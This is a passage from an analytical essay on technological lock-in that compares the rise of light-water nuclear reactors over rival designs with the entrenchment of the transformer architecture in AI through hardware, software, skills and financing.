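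In August and September 2023, engineers from Tsinghua University tested passive cooling by cutting off the power supply to a reactor producing 200 megawatts of heat, four-fifths of its maximum. The blowers and water pumps stopped, the control rods dropped, and the decay heat escaped through the vessel without active cooling. This was the first such demonstration at commercial scale (The Chemical Engineer, *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*). In a separate test on a 30-megawatt Japanese gas-cooled reactor, the operators stopped the cooling without inserting the control rods. Japan's atomic energy agency reported that the rising temperature reduced the reactor's output, which settled at about 1.2% (JAEA, 2025). Water-cooled panels around the vessel were still removing heat during the test.

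"Inherently safe" is too strong a description of either reactor. *Analyzing the Role of Values and Ideals*, an article on energy and politics, distinguishes two uses of the phrase. Weinberg meant passive safety with a very small chance of an accident, about one in a billion reactor-years, while the IAEA meant that failure was impossible and applied the phrase only to particular features. GRS follows the IAEA's usage in saying that the Chinese plant has inherently safe characteristics. The tests did not include a broken pipe, so GRS relies on calculations for that case. Air could oxidize the graphite, though a serious amount would enter only if there were two leaks at once. Water from the steam generator could corrode the core and increase the chain reaction.

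Lyman's review came out two years before the Chinese tests and was sceptical of the whole family of reactors. The coated fuel holds in its radioactive material up to about 1,600°C but releases it faster above that, and its performance depends on nearly flawless manufacture. Designers also use the fuel's strength as a reason to leave out the leak-tight containment that limited the damage at Three Mile Island. Lyman concluded that much more testing was needed to show whether these reactors would be significantly safer. The Chinese tests answer part of this by showing that a reactor of useful size can survive a loss of cooling, but they don't settle the questions about fuel quality or containment.

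This safety also takes more space. A station generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity would need ten of the Chinese reactors. Lyman notes that a larger core producing the same power is generally easier to cool but can cost more. A light-water core is compact, which makes it dangerous when cooling fails but also helps a single reactor produce enough power for a city.

Some light-water reactors can also be cooled after an accident without pumps. The AP1000, a pressurized-water reactor from Westinghouse, has a large tank of water above its steel containment. After an accident, gravity draws the water down the outside of the steel, and the water carries heat away as it evaporates. The design needs no outside power or operator action for the first three days, when decay heat is greatest. That would have given the crews at Fukushima time to bring in equipment. *The role of advanced nuclear reactors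 and fuel cycles*, a review article, notes that new designs include passive systems whether or not they are water-cooled, but that the fuels and coolants of the other designs can add advantages, such as a greater capacity to absorb heat. The AP1000 was still expensive to build. Lyman reports that utilities abandoned two in South Carolina partway through construction and that the cost of two in Georgia doubled.

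### Deaths per unit of electricity

All of these risks are small compared with those of fossil fuels. Figures compiled by the research website Our World in Data give about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. Most of the coal deaths come from air pollution.

The nuclear figure depends heavily on how many people Chernobyl killed or will kill. Estimates range from 200 to 985,000, according to The New Atlantis, because researchers disagree about the effects of very small doses and about whose deaths to count. Nuclear plants have generated very roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so Chernobyl adds about 0.002 deaths per terawatt-hour on the lowest estimate and about 10 on the highest.

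| Source of the estimate | Chernobyl deaths | Per terawatt-hour of all nuclear electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Shellenberger, a campaigner for nuclear power | 200 | 0.002 |
| Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN and other agencies | 4,000 | 0.04 |
| Lisbeth Gronlund, Union of Concerned Scientists | At least 27,000 | 0.27 |
| A 2007 Russian publication | 985,000 | 10 |

Even the highest estimate, which attributes the death of every member of the Chernobyl cleanup crews to the accident, leaves nuclear power's death rate well below coal's. The rate for light-water reactors alone is lower still, because the Chernobyl reactor was of another type. But this comparison can't establish whether light water was the best choice of reactor, because molten-salt reactors have never supplied commercial electricity and sodium-cooled ones have supplied too little for their death rate to mean much. A country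 that built light-water reactors instead of coal plants almost certainly saved lives, but it might have saved about as many with CANDU reactors.

### What people could have known in 1955, in 1970 and now

In 1955 nobody had good grounds for calling light water the more dangerous choice. Engineers understood decay heat, but they were planning small reactors. Shippingport's core produced about 230 megawatts of heat, slightly less than one of the Chinese reactors does. Cost forecasts favoured gas-graphite but were too uncertain to justify choosing any single design. The AEC's avoidable mistake was to leave gas cooling out of its 1954 plan, since a trial plant would have shown whether the forecasts were right.

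By 1970 utilities were ordering light-water reactors many times larger than Shippingport, and their safety depended on emergency cooling that nobody had tested at full scale. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water failed to reach the model core. The AEC's public hearings on emergency cooling began in 1972, lasted 23 months and filled 22,000 pages. Weinberg and colleagues later judged that the systems had been more than adequate, but a careful buyer in 1970 could not have known that. The buyer also had no clearly safer reactor to order. Fermi 1 had partly melted, the molten-salt experiment had produced no electricity, and nobody had yet designed the small helium-cooled reactor that can shed its own heat. The evidence favored slower growth in reactor size and continued work on alternatives over a switch to another type of reactor.

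Light water has not been proven the more expensive choice, and its operating record has improved greatly since Cowan wrote. The safety case against it is stronger in one respect, because both of its major accidents followed from a compact core under high pressure, and the Chinese tests show that a reactor can avoid that weakness. Yet the reactor in those tests descends from a German design that came after light water had already won the market, and the best passive light-water designs have narrowed the safety gap. The history therefore offers little support for the claim that a safer, finished reactor was passed over. It better supports the more modest claim that light water's success left less money and fewer customers for designs that might have become safer sooner.

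## What happened to those who chose other reactors

Britain and Canada kept building reactors of their own design after most countries, including France, had adopted light-water reactors. Their experience is some evidence of how strong the lock-in was. If it was very strong, a country that held out should have been much worse off for it, even when its reactors worked well.

### Britain's gas-cooled reactors

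Britain, like the United States, based its civilian nuclear programme on a type of reactor first developed for military use. The physicist Richard Jones tells the story in the Soft Machines blog post *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme*. Britain had no enrichment plant when it began making plutonium for bombs, so its first reactors had to use natural uranium and graphite. Calder Hall, which opened in 1956, added a closed carbon dioxide cooling circuit and produced electricity as well as plutonium. The Magnox power stations developed from it.

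In 1965 the government had to choose a successor to Magnox. For Dungeness B, a station on the Kent coast, the main candidates were the AGR and an American boiling-water reactor that some British manufacturers wanted to build under licence. The Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that had designed the AGR, assessed the bids with the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the country's largest electricity supplier. They found the AGR cheaper.

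*When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023) shows from government archives that hardly anyone else could check the assessment. Alec Cairncross, who headed the government's economists, suspected that it was biased. Scientific advisers at the Ministry of Power could not give an independent view because the CEGB refused to show them the figures. Officials in the ministry's electricity division worried that the design of the pressure vessel was essentially unfinished, but their concern did not reach the Treasury, which had its own doubts. Ministers wanted an export success and went ahead.

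The AGR prototype produced 32 megawatts. The new reactors were to produce about 600 each, nearly 19 times as much. American utilities were also ordering ahead of experience, but their increase in scale in 1968 was less than fivefold. Dungeness B was due in 1970, but its builders did not finish it until 1983, and its cost more than doubled in real terms. Three groups of companies built the first five AGR stations to three different designs, which limited what they could learn from one another. No foreign country bought an AGR.

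By 1974 the CEGB wanted American pressurized-water reactors. The Labour government elected that year chose another British design, the steam-generating heavy-water reactor, which used heavy water as the moderator and ordinary boiling water as the coolant. Britain had only a 100-megawatt prototype of this design, and the government dropped the plan in 1978 without building a full-size plant. Kelsey thinks the Conservatives might have switched to light water if they had won the 1974 election.

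Cowan dates Britain's turn to light water to 1977–78, which is too early. In 1977 the Cabinet's policy advisers recommended American designs for any long-term programme, estimating that they would save £15–20 billion over 20 years. But ministers ordered two more AGR stations and refused to commit to the pressurized-water reactor. Britain's first such reactor, Sizewell B, did not produce electricity until 1995.

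### How costly a mistake was the AGR?

In 1977 the economist David Henderson called the AGR and the supersonic airliner Concorde "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind". He estimated that the two programmes together had lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices. He thought that the engineers who favoured these projects had controlled the advice ministers received, and that the civil service's habits of secrecy and anonymity had kept doubts from spreading between departments. Kelsey largely agrees, but found that ministers had also heard warnings and ignored them.

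Jones is more sympathetic to the engineers. Britain led the world in gas cooling, and they believed that the AGR was the better reactor. It also seemed likely to lead first to higher-temperature gas-cooled reactors and then to fast breeders, while light water seemed to offer only small improvements. Some British experts doubted that pressurized-water reactors were safe. The best known was Alan Cottrell, the government's chief scientific adviser from 1971 to 1974. His objections came too late to explain the 1965 choice but may help explain why Britain kept to it.

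Jones calls the decision a case of technological lock-in to Britain's own reactor. This seems right, since in the early 1960s the Atomic Energy Authority had more than 41,000 employees and received about a third of the government's spending on civil research. A design that few other countries use can still be entrenched at home, with powerful supporters who have little reason to look for its faults.

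Henderson judged the AGR early in its life. Hinkley Point B, which started up in 1976, ran until 2022, and eight AGRs are still operating. Construction of the later stations also went better. Torness, in Scotland, took eight years to build, the same as Sizewell B. In 1980 the government expected Torness to cost £1.1 billion, which Jones considers close to the final cost of Sizewell B, though the Torness figure is a forecast rather than a final cost.

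Light-water reactors have not been cheap in Britain either. Hinkley Point C, a station with two French pressurized-water reactors, was supposed to cost £18 billion in 2015 prices and open in 2025. Thomas (2025), an energy-policy specialist who doubts that any new reactors will be economical, reports in *The Next Nuclear Renaissance?* that the estimate has since risen to as much as £35 billion, also in 2015 prices, and that the opening may slip to 2032. Britain might therefore have lost some of the money that Henderson blamed the AGR for losing whichever large reactor it had built.

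Light water's lead hurt the AGR more abroad than in Britain. Kelsey suggests that the AGR might have sold well if the Americans had not been competing. Instead, Britain had to recover the whole cost of developing the design and correcting its faults from 14 reactors at home.

### Canada's heavy-water reactors

Canada did better than Britain with its own reactor design. It had worked with heavy water since the Second World War and had plenty of uranium but no enrichment plant. Ontario's public utility brought 20 CANDU reactors into service between 1971 and 1993, and the type still supplies about half of the province's electricity. In Cowan's figures, heavy-water plants had a higher load factor than light-water ones. The last Ontario station, Darlington, went far over budget, but so did many American plants of the same period. Much of Canada's advantage over Britain probably came from its more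 concentrated industry, which built similar reactors in groups of four.

Canada exported only a dozen CANDU reactors, to six countries. South Korea bought four and China two, but both then built mostly light-water plants. India bought two and learned to build its own. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada then ended its help, and India had to continue alone. The CANDU's ability to refuel while running was an attraction, but it also suits a country that wants plutonium for weapons, which made exports politically delicate. Its natural-uranium fuel became less of an attraction once the United States was selling enriched uranium on generous terms.

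Ontario's next reactor will be a light-water design. In May 2025 the province approved construction of GE-Hitachi's BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt boiling-water reactor. Nobody had built one before, and the Canadian regulator planned to review the design in detail during construction. Thomas reports that a new CANDU design, the Monark, seems to interest only Canada. Size may explain Ontario's choice just as well as lock-in does, because the province wanted a smaller reactor than the Monark, which would produce about 1,000 megawatts. But even a new light-water design benefits from operators' 65 years of experience with other light-water reactors. Thomas is sceptical about the economics of small reactors, but he accepts that this experience should make the light-water ones reliable.

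Canada's record suggests that light water's lock-in was weaker inside a committed country than in the world market. Canada, a medium-sized country, ran a different type of reactor well for half a century but could not attract enough foreign buyers to share the large cost of developing the next model. NuScale, an American company, said in 2023 that it had spent $1.8 billion on its small light-water reactor, and Westinghouse estimated in 2014 that it would have to sell 30 to 50 of its own small light-water reactors to recover its development costs.

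### Crises and niche markets

In a 1996 paper on electric cars, Cowan and Staffan Hultén named three ways out of lock-in: a crisis in the established technology, regulation, and niche markets where a new technology can improve before it faces the main competition. In Nuclear Engineering International, John Lindberg applied all three to reactors.

Light-water reactors have been through several crises, including Three Mile Island, Fukushima and repeated cost overruns. Lindberg finds that none of these led governments or utilities to push for other designs, and expects that a loss of confidence in light water would end nuclear construction altogether. The history so far supports this in both Europe and the United States. Thomas recounts that after Fukushima, European utilities in competitive electricity markets could not justify new reactors of any kind to their shareholders. A utility that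 gives up on light water can buy gas or wind turbines instead, so a rival reactor design has to beat those as well as light water.

Niche uses look more promising, because light-water reactors started in one, powering submarines. Lindberg suggests that other reactors could begin by treating nuclear waste, supplying power to remote places, desalinating water or heating factories.

Supplying heat for industry can be difficult. Helium-cooled reactors run hotter than light-water ones, and their supporters hope to use them to make hydrogen efficiently, which requires more than 800°C. Existing ones have reached only about 750°C, according to Thomas, and the 950–1,000°C that planners originally wanted would require expensive new materials. The British government funds work on these reactors but has said it knows of no fully commercial proposal that could arrive in time to help meet its 2050 climate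 target.

A newer niche is electricity for data centres, whose owners may pay extra for a steady low-carbon supply. In 2025 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, agreed to buy electricity for Google's data centres from Hermes 2, a reactor planned by the California company Kairos Power. The design uses coated fuel like that in China's helium-cooled reactors but cools it with molten salt. Google's money could support this design as the Navy's supported light water, though on a far smaller scale.

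### Licensing rules written for light water

Reactor regulation has mostly favoured the established design, whereas car regulation can help a newcomer by limiting exhaust fumes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing when Congress abolished the AEC in the mid-1970s. Its basic rules, known as Part 50, date from 1956, and the NRC (2026) acknowledges in a press release that they "were built around light-water reactor technology".

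One of these rules, for example, limits how hot zirconium cladding may get when a reactor loses its cooling water. A developer whose reactor has neither has to work out which rules apply, request exemptions from the others, and persuade the NRC that different features make the plant equally safe. These steps take time and specialist staff, and a light-water developer can skip many of them.

*A Roadmap for U.S. Nuclear Energy Innovation* (Lester, 2016) said that the developer of a radically different reactor might have to spend a billion dollars or more on licensing, with no clear milestones and no certainty of approval. The NRC had little incentive to change this. About 90% of its budget came from fees paid by the operators of existing plants, most of whom had no interest in paying for rules that would help other designs. Some NRC officials wanted customer commitments before starting work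 on new rules, but no customer would commit to a reactor that might never get a licence.

TerraPower, co-founded by Bill Gates, said that it would not build its first reactor in the United States because of this problem. In 2015 it signed an agreement with a Chinese state company, and Lester thought it almost certain that the reactor would be built in China. American restrictions on nuclear exports later ended that plan.

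The NRC issued new rules, Part 53, on March 25, 2026. They apply to any type of reactor, set safety standards that are not tied to light water, and make more use of each design's own risk analysis. Developers can get approval in stages and no longer need exemptions from light-water requirements. The rules took effect on April 29, and developers can still choose the older ones, according to *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The NRC says that Part 53 could greatly reduce the time and cost of licensing, but this won't be clear until several applications have been completed. Developers must still produce test data to support their risk analysis, while light-water reactors already have decades of such data.

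### Natrium, Kairos and the test reactors

Other types of reactor could still get a construction permit under the old rules. On March 4, 2026, the NRC (2026) approved one for TerraPower's Natrium plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled fast reactor with a store of hot salt that can temporarily raise its output to 500 megawatts. TerraPower had applied in March 2024, and the NRC says its staff finished the technical review in under 18 months. The Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor* (2026) notes that the permit came under Part 50. It was the first the NRC had ever issued for a commercial non-light-water power reactor, according to the DOE Office of Nuclear Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026). (The AEC had licensed the earlier ones, such as Fort St. Vrain.) TerraPower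 still needs a separate licence to operate the plant.

Construction officially began in April. In September the main contractor, Bechtel, left the project but agreed to finish a sodium test building on the site. TerraPower said it would seek new bids and keep to its schedule (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). It still expects the plant to enter service in 2031 (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026). TerraPower and Bechtel had failed to agree on terms for the next phase, and by mid-October TerraPower had not named a replacement (Meadows, *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo*, 2026).

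Kairos is taking smaller steps. It is building a test reactor at Oak Ridge, Hermes, which will produce heat but no electricity, and Hermes 2 is to follow. By early September 2026 it had finished a first round of tests of the concrete shielding and remote maintenance equipment in a mock-up of the space that will hold the Hermes 2 reactor (World Nuclear News' *Kairos completes first phase of testing in ETU 3 reactor mockup* (2026)). Later that month Kairos announced that it had agreed with the South Korean construction company Samsung C&T to pursue an investment. Building mock-ups and test reactors first is slower than TerraPower's approach, but it avoids the kind of leap in size that hurt the AGR.

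The US Department of Energy has also opened a route that bypasses the NRC for test reactors. *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (Patel, 2026) reports that the department selected 11 projects in August 2025 and that five reactors had started a chain reaction a year later. The fifth, in Texas, is a test reactor for making isotopes, another possible niche. The NRC has proposed letting developers reuse such tests and authorizations when they apply for a commercial licence. But starting a chain reaction is an early step. The sodium-graphite and molten-salt experiments of the 1960s got well beyond it, and neither led to a commercial reactor.

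Thomas considers such designs "a long-term hope" at most. The international forum that promotes them expected some to be on the market by 2025 and now expects none before 2050. Engineers have worked on several of them for more than 50 years, and few of the companies now developing them have ever supplied a reactor. Thomas goes too far in saying that nobody has built a molten-salt reactor, since Oak Ridge ran one for four years. The article also predates the Natrium permit, which shows that a company new to the business can get a different design through an American safety review. Bechtel's departure supports Thomas's point about inexperience, because TerraPower now has to replace its most experienced builder.

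Even if Natrium and Hermes 2 both succeed, light water's share will barely change at first. In December 2025, 92% of the reactors under construction worldwide were light-water reactors. China was building nearly half of the world total that year, and most of its orders since 2015 have been for two pressurized-water designs, one of them based on Westinghouse's AP1000. China also runs the helium-cooled plant at Shidaowan and the experimental molten-salt reactor, so it has more of the alternatives in operation than any other country. If China ordered one of these alternatives in quantity, it would reduce light water's dominance more than any project now under way in the United States.

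## What entrenches the dominant AI architecture

Other reactor types compete in a market whose fuel supply, licensing rules and test data developed around light-water reactors. The fourth premise of the lock-in argument is that similar forces act on AI architectures. If so, people's use of the dominant AI design should be making it more attractive and harder to switch away from. Hardware, software, skills and borrowed money could each have this effect, though they may act at different levels of the design.

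### How video games paid for neural networks

Researchers had most of the ideas behind deep learning long before they could make it work. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) traces backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988, and deep networks for images to the 1980s. Most of the field took the approach seriously only about three decades later. Hooker blames the delay largely on hardware. She uses "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better.

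Most of the work in running a neural network is multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers). A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. Processing 1,000 tokens through it takes about 16.8 billion multiplications and produces about 4.1 million output numbers. None of these outputs depends on another, so a machine with thousands of simple processors can work on thousands of them at once. Older CPUs, the ordinary processors in computers, mostly carried out instructions one after another and fetched their data through a single channel to memory, which made networks with many layers impractical to train.

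In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers built several parallel machines for AI, but most of them were suited to logic programs written in LISP and Prolog, the field's main languages. The few neural-network chips soon disappeared because each new version was expensive and there was no mass market to fund it.

Video games created a mass market for graphics chips (GPUs). Drawing a scene means doing the same simple arithmetic on a huge number of points, so GPUs have many small processors that work side by side. In the 2000s researchers began training neural networks on them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

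The transformer suited these chips even better than earlier language models, which were usually recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time, because each step needs the result of the step before. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which greatly reduces traffic between the chip and its memory. A weight typically takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A chip that fetches the weights to process one token therefore does about one operation per byte fetched, but if it processes 1,000 tokens with them, it does about 1,000. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that fetching a number from main memory can take hundreds of times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. A recurrent network can make up some of the difference by reading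 many texts in parallel, but it still has to go through each one step by step.

### Gamers and the Navy

The gaming market played much the same part in AI as the submarine programme did in nuclear power. The Navy paid for early reactor development because it wanted a compact reactor, and gamers paid for early GPU development because they wanted realistic pictures. Neither was looking for the best technology for the later market. Hooker calls the arrival of GPUs in AI a "hardware fluke", and a lead that began this way is at least partly contingent.

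The Navy paid for a complete reactor design, and much of what its engineers learned applied only to water-cooled reactors. Gamers' spending funded the development of GPUs, which do parallel arithmetic cheaply and so help any method that performs the same operation on many numbers. Transformers benefit, but so do most of their current rivals, including state-space layers and diffusion models.

Designs that need a different kind of computation lose out. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a type of image-recognition model meant to better handle rotated objects and how parts make up a whole. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported that these networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips. Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell how an idea would have done on other hardware, and does not claim that capsule networks would otherwise have won.

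Neural-network researchers were already calling for highly parallel machines in the early 1980s. Without video games, deep learning would probably still have arrived, but later.

### Chips designed for the models that won

Once deep learning was making money, companies began designing chips for it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) reports that Google's first such chip, the TPU, performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt on neural networks as competing processors. This is a clear case of increasing returns, because companies funded the chips in response to the popularity of neural networks, and the chips then made neural networks cheaper to run.

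Hooker explains why such chips tend to serve established methods. A new generation typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it makes commercial sense only if people will use it for more than about three years. Designers therefore choose operations they are confident customers will still need, such as matrix multiplication, over untested ideas from university laboratories.

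The more specialized the chips are, the more this entrenches the transformer in particular. Start-ups such as Etched and d-Matrix are designing chips specifically for transformers. If such chips took over, replacing the transformer would mean replacing the hardware too. So far, though, GPUs still dominate, with about 80% of revenue from AI chips according to Patel and Singh, and they can run many kinds of model. Yazdanbakhsh, who works at Google DeepMind, worries that specialized chips could narrow the choice of methods too early, but warns that a chip built for the transformers of 2020 may be outdated if those of 2025 use a new kind of attention. That risk gives chip designers a reason to keep their products flexible.

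Developers have also spent years adapting the transformer to today's chips, which is partly why it fits them. When a transformer generates text, it stores data about every earlier token and reads all of it to produce the next one. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, this data would take up 19 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens, the length of a short article. At 128,000 tokens, far more than GPT-3 could handle, it would take up 618 gigabytes, compared with 350 for the model's weights. In later models, groups of attention calculations share stored data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 that Patel and Singh list needs only 43 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. They see these changes as a response to hardware limits rather than an attempt to make better models.

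### Software, skills and the price of exploring

Software makes a common design even more convenient. Most researchers build neural networks with free libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes such libraries as tools built to make backpropagation easy. Someone who wants to train a network without backpropagation has to rewrite much of this software.

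Even a modest change to an architecture can mean giving up well-tuned code. Some of the French company Mistral's early models used a form of attention that uses fewer computing resources because each token looks back only a limited distance. Mistral appears to have dropped it in Mistral Small 3.1. Raschka (2025), in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, speculates that ordinary attention may have run faster because engineers had thoroughly optimized its code.

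Fishman and Hancox-Li say that skills and intuition also entrench the dominant architecture. Researchers have spent years learning how to train neural networks well, and have published far more about them than about any other method. A newcomer to a neglected method has fewer tools, fewer colleagues to ask and less chance of an exciting result.

They describe the outcome as a biased version of the choice between exploiting a known method and exploring a new one. Each time researchers exploit the known method, it becomes cheaper to exploit again, so the rival becomes relatively more expensive even if its own cost hasn't changed. Suppose an improvement to either method costs 10 at first, and each improvement makes the next one for that method 10% cheaper. After ten improvements to the established method, its next one costs about 3.5, while the first improvement to the rival still costs 10.

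This is close to Arthur's model, and it likewise holds only while returns keep rising. Fishman and Hancox-Li also accept that finding out whether another approach would do better requires investing a similar amount in it, the difficulty that Liebowitz and Margolis raised.

Testing an architecture fairly at full size has also become more expensive. According to Patel and Singh, training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and training the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 took about 6.3 × 10²⁴, 20 times as many. Cheaper computing has offset part of the increase. A small trial costs much less, but it may not predict how a design will perform at full size. Transformers have an advantage because developers know how transformer performance improves with size and data, as Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenging Quadratic Attention*. A company about to pay for a huge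 training run has good reason to choose a design whose results it can forecast, much as a utility prefers a reactor with a long operating record.

Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models, can push researchers out of an established design as well as keep them in it. A new design has to compete with scores that others reached after years of tuning. But researchers also have more to gain from publishing a new method than from tuning an old one, so a good old method can lose to a new one that simply had more computing power. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite metric learning, in which a model learns to judge how similar two things are. A decade of reported progress there turned out to be very small after accounting for the extra computing.

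### Hundreds of billions of dollars a year

AI's fastest-growing commitments are financial. The five largest technology companies together spent more than $400 billion on data centres in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Patel and Singh quote. Companies are also borrowing much of the money they need. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

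These commitments resemble the American reactor orders of the late 1960s in that companies are building capacity before they know what it will earn. But a data centre's buildings, power connections, cooling equipment and chips would mostly be just as useful to a company that replaced attention with some other layer, whereas a half-finished light-water plant could only be completed as a light-water plant.

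Data centres would be much less useful to a company that found a way to do without large-scale computing. Lenders expect repayment even if someone invents a better approach, so a heavily indebted company needs methods that keep its data centres in use and bring in revenue soon. This debt therefore entrenches the practice of scaling learned systems far more than it entrenches the transformer.

Even a company that sees the danger of relying on one approach has little reason to fund alternatives because, as Klinger and colleagues point out, much of the benefit would go to others. They cite an economic model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers concentrate on the leading technology, though society would be better off if some of them kept working on the runner-up.

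### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger and colleagues also tried to measure whether this crowding had happened. They collected 1.84 million papers posted on a widely used public repository up to August 2020 and picked out the AI papers by category and characteristic vocabulary. They then used a statistical model to sort the words of the abstracts into more than 550 topics.

They measured the diversity of these topics in three ways. The first was balance, or how evenly the papers were spread across topics. The second, named after the economist Martin Weitzman, adds up how different the topics are from one another and ignores how many papers each one has. The third, the Rao–Stirling index, combines the two ideas:

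*D* = Σ *pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ*

*pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are the shares of two different topics, *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between them, and the sum runs over every ordered pair. Topics that often appear in the same papers count as close. If a field has two topics at a distance of 1 and each has half the papers, *D* is 0.5. If one topic grows to 90% of the papers, *D* falls to 0.18.

Diversity rose strongly after 2012 on the first and third measures, then stagnated from 2017. On the second, it rose earlier and also levelled off in most versions. The results were broadly similar when Klinger and colleagues changed their definition of AI, used another topic model or sampled the same number of papers from each year. The transformer appeared in 2017, so it can hardly have caused a plateau that began that year.

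Research involving companies was less diverse than other research on all three measures. It concentrated on areas such as computer vision, language, online recommendations and hardware for deep learning, with less work on health, ethics and evolutionary methods. The evidence is weaker for individual organizations. In a comparison of 188 of them, companies' research was less diverse in all 12 calculations based on balance or the Rao–Stirling index, but the gap was statistically significant at the 5% level in only three. Some of the organizations with the narrowest research were leading universities, including Stanford and MIT.

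Papers involving companies were also more influential, averaging 26 citations against 14 for other papers. They still received about twice as many after Klinger and colleagues controlled for topic, year and number of institutions. This fits the idea that companies steer the field, but could also mean that they hire the best researchers or can afford the most impressive experiments. The study was not designed to separate these explanations.

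The study's main limitation as evidence of architectural lock-in is that it measures topics, not designs. A paper on medical scans and a paper on translation count as diverse even if both use the same kind of network. The field could thus have converged on one architecture while its topics became more varied, or the reverse. Most of the measures are also relative, and AI research was growing fast, reaching 20% of all papers on the repository by the first half of 2020. A topic's share could therefore shrink while the amount of research on it grew. Finally, the data end before the language models that now dominate the industry. The study is reasonable evidence that research topics had stopped diversifying by 2020, but it can't show how entrenched any design is in 2026.

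### How alike today's models are

The designs themselves are better evidence. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, keeps an online gallery of diagrams showing how such models are built. It contained 93 diagrams in early December 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*). Nearly all the models consist of the same kind of block, repeated dozens of times. Each block has one part that mixes information between tokens and another, called the feed-forward part, that processes each token separately.

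In the comparison he began in 2025, Raschka was struck by how closely the leading open models of 2024 and 2025 resembled GPT-2, from 2019. Developers had changed, for example, how the model tracks word order and how its attention calculations share data. Many had also split the feed-forward part into "experts", only a few of which process each token. China's DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This saves a great deal of computing, but the experts all have the same structure, as *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol 2026), a polemic against the transformer's dominance, points out.

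Developers also copy one another. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 is a scaled-up version of DeepSeek V3, and Mistral used the same design for one of its large models. When a company publishes a design that works, others can use it without paying for the experiments behind it, so the design tends to spread.

Yet it may not matter much which member of the family a developer chooses. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka (2026) reviewed ten model releases from January and February 2026 and concluded that their performance probably depended more on data and training than on architecture. Trinity Large and GLM-4.5, which are similar in size, differ in several components, but their base models performed practically the same. This suggests that being locked into one member of the family would sacrifice little performance. It doesn't show how a design from outside the family would perform with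 the same data and training.

Raschka can only diagram models whose developers disclose their designs. The companies behind the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep most of these details secret, so their models could be more unusual than the open ones.

### Did the transformer simply win on merit?

When the transformer was introduced in 2017, recurrent networks were the standard for language, and convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, were the standard for vision. Both had the software, experienced researchers and years of tuning that are supposed to protect an established design, and convolutional networks also ran very well on GPUs. Yet Fishman and Hancox-Li report that by 2022 transformers led the main rankings in language, image classification and speech recognition.

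Lock-in does not easily explain the transformer's rise, because the transformer beat designs that had a head start. Its inventors were working on translation, but it displaced the established designs in other fields. Nothing comparable happened with light-water reactors. VHS is a better parallel, because it overtook Betamax despite arriving later.

Theory also supports the transformer. A state-space layer stores what it has read in a fixed-size summary. That summary needs at least *N* × *b* bits to allow recall of any one of *N* unrelated facts, each *b* bits long, so it loses information when the text is long enough. A transformer avoids this by keeping data on every token. Fichtl and colleagues conclude that the alternatives that need less computation mostly share the transformer's theoretical limits and add some of their own.

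But part of the transformer's lead over its rivals came from engineering improvements that also help other architectures. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite work in which researchers gave convolutional networks some of the improvements introduced alongside transformers, and the older networks became competitive on large image datasets. If researchers had chosen architectures on merit alone, they might have tried this before switching.

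No one can fully separate the transformer's merits from the hardware it runs on. Much of what makes it good is that it trains quickly on GPUs, which helps anyone who owns GPUs but might not carry over to a different kind of chip. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe two ideas from biology. Real neurons transform each input before adding the inputs together. Making an artificial network do the same can take as little as one changed line of code, so hardware is probably not why the idea hasn't caught on. Real neurons also save energy by sending signals only when their inputs change. Researchers have proposed networks of this kind since the 1990s, but standard chips run them badly. The hardware lottery plausibly explains why these networks haven't caught on, though nobody knows how good they would be on chips made for them.

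### How firmly each level is fixed

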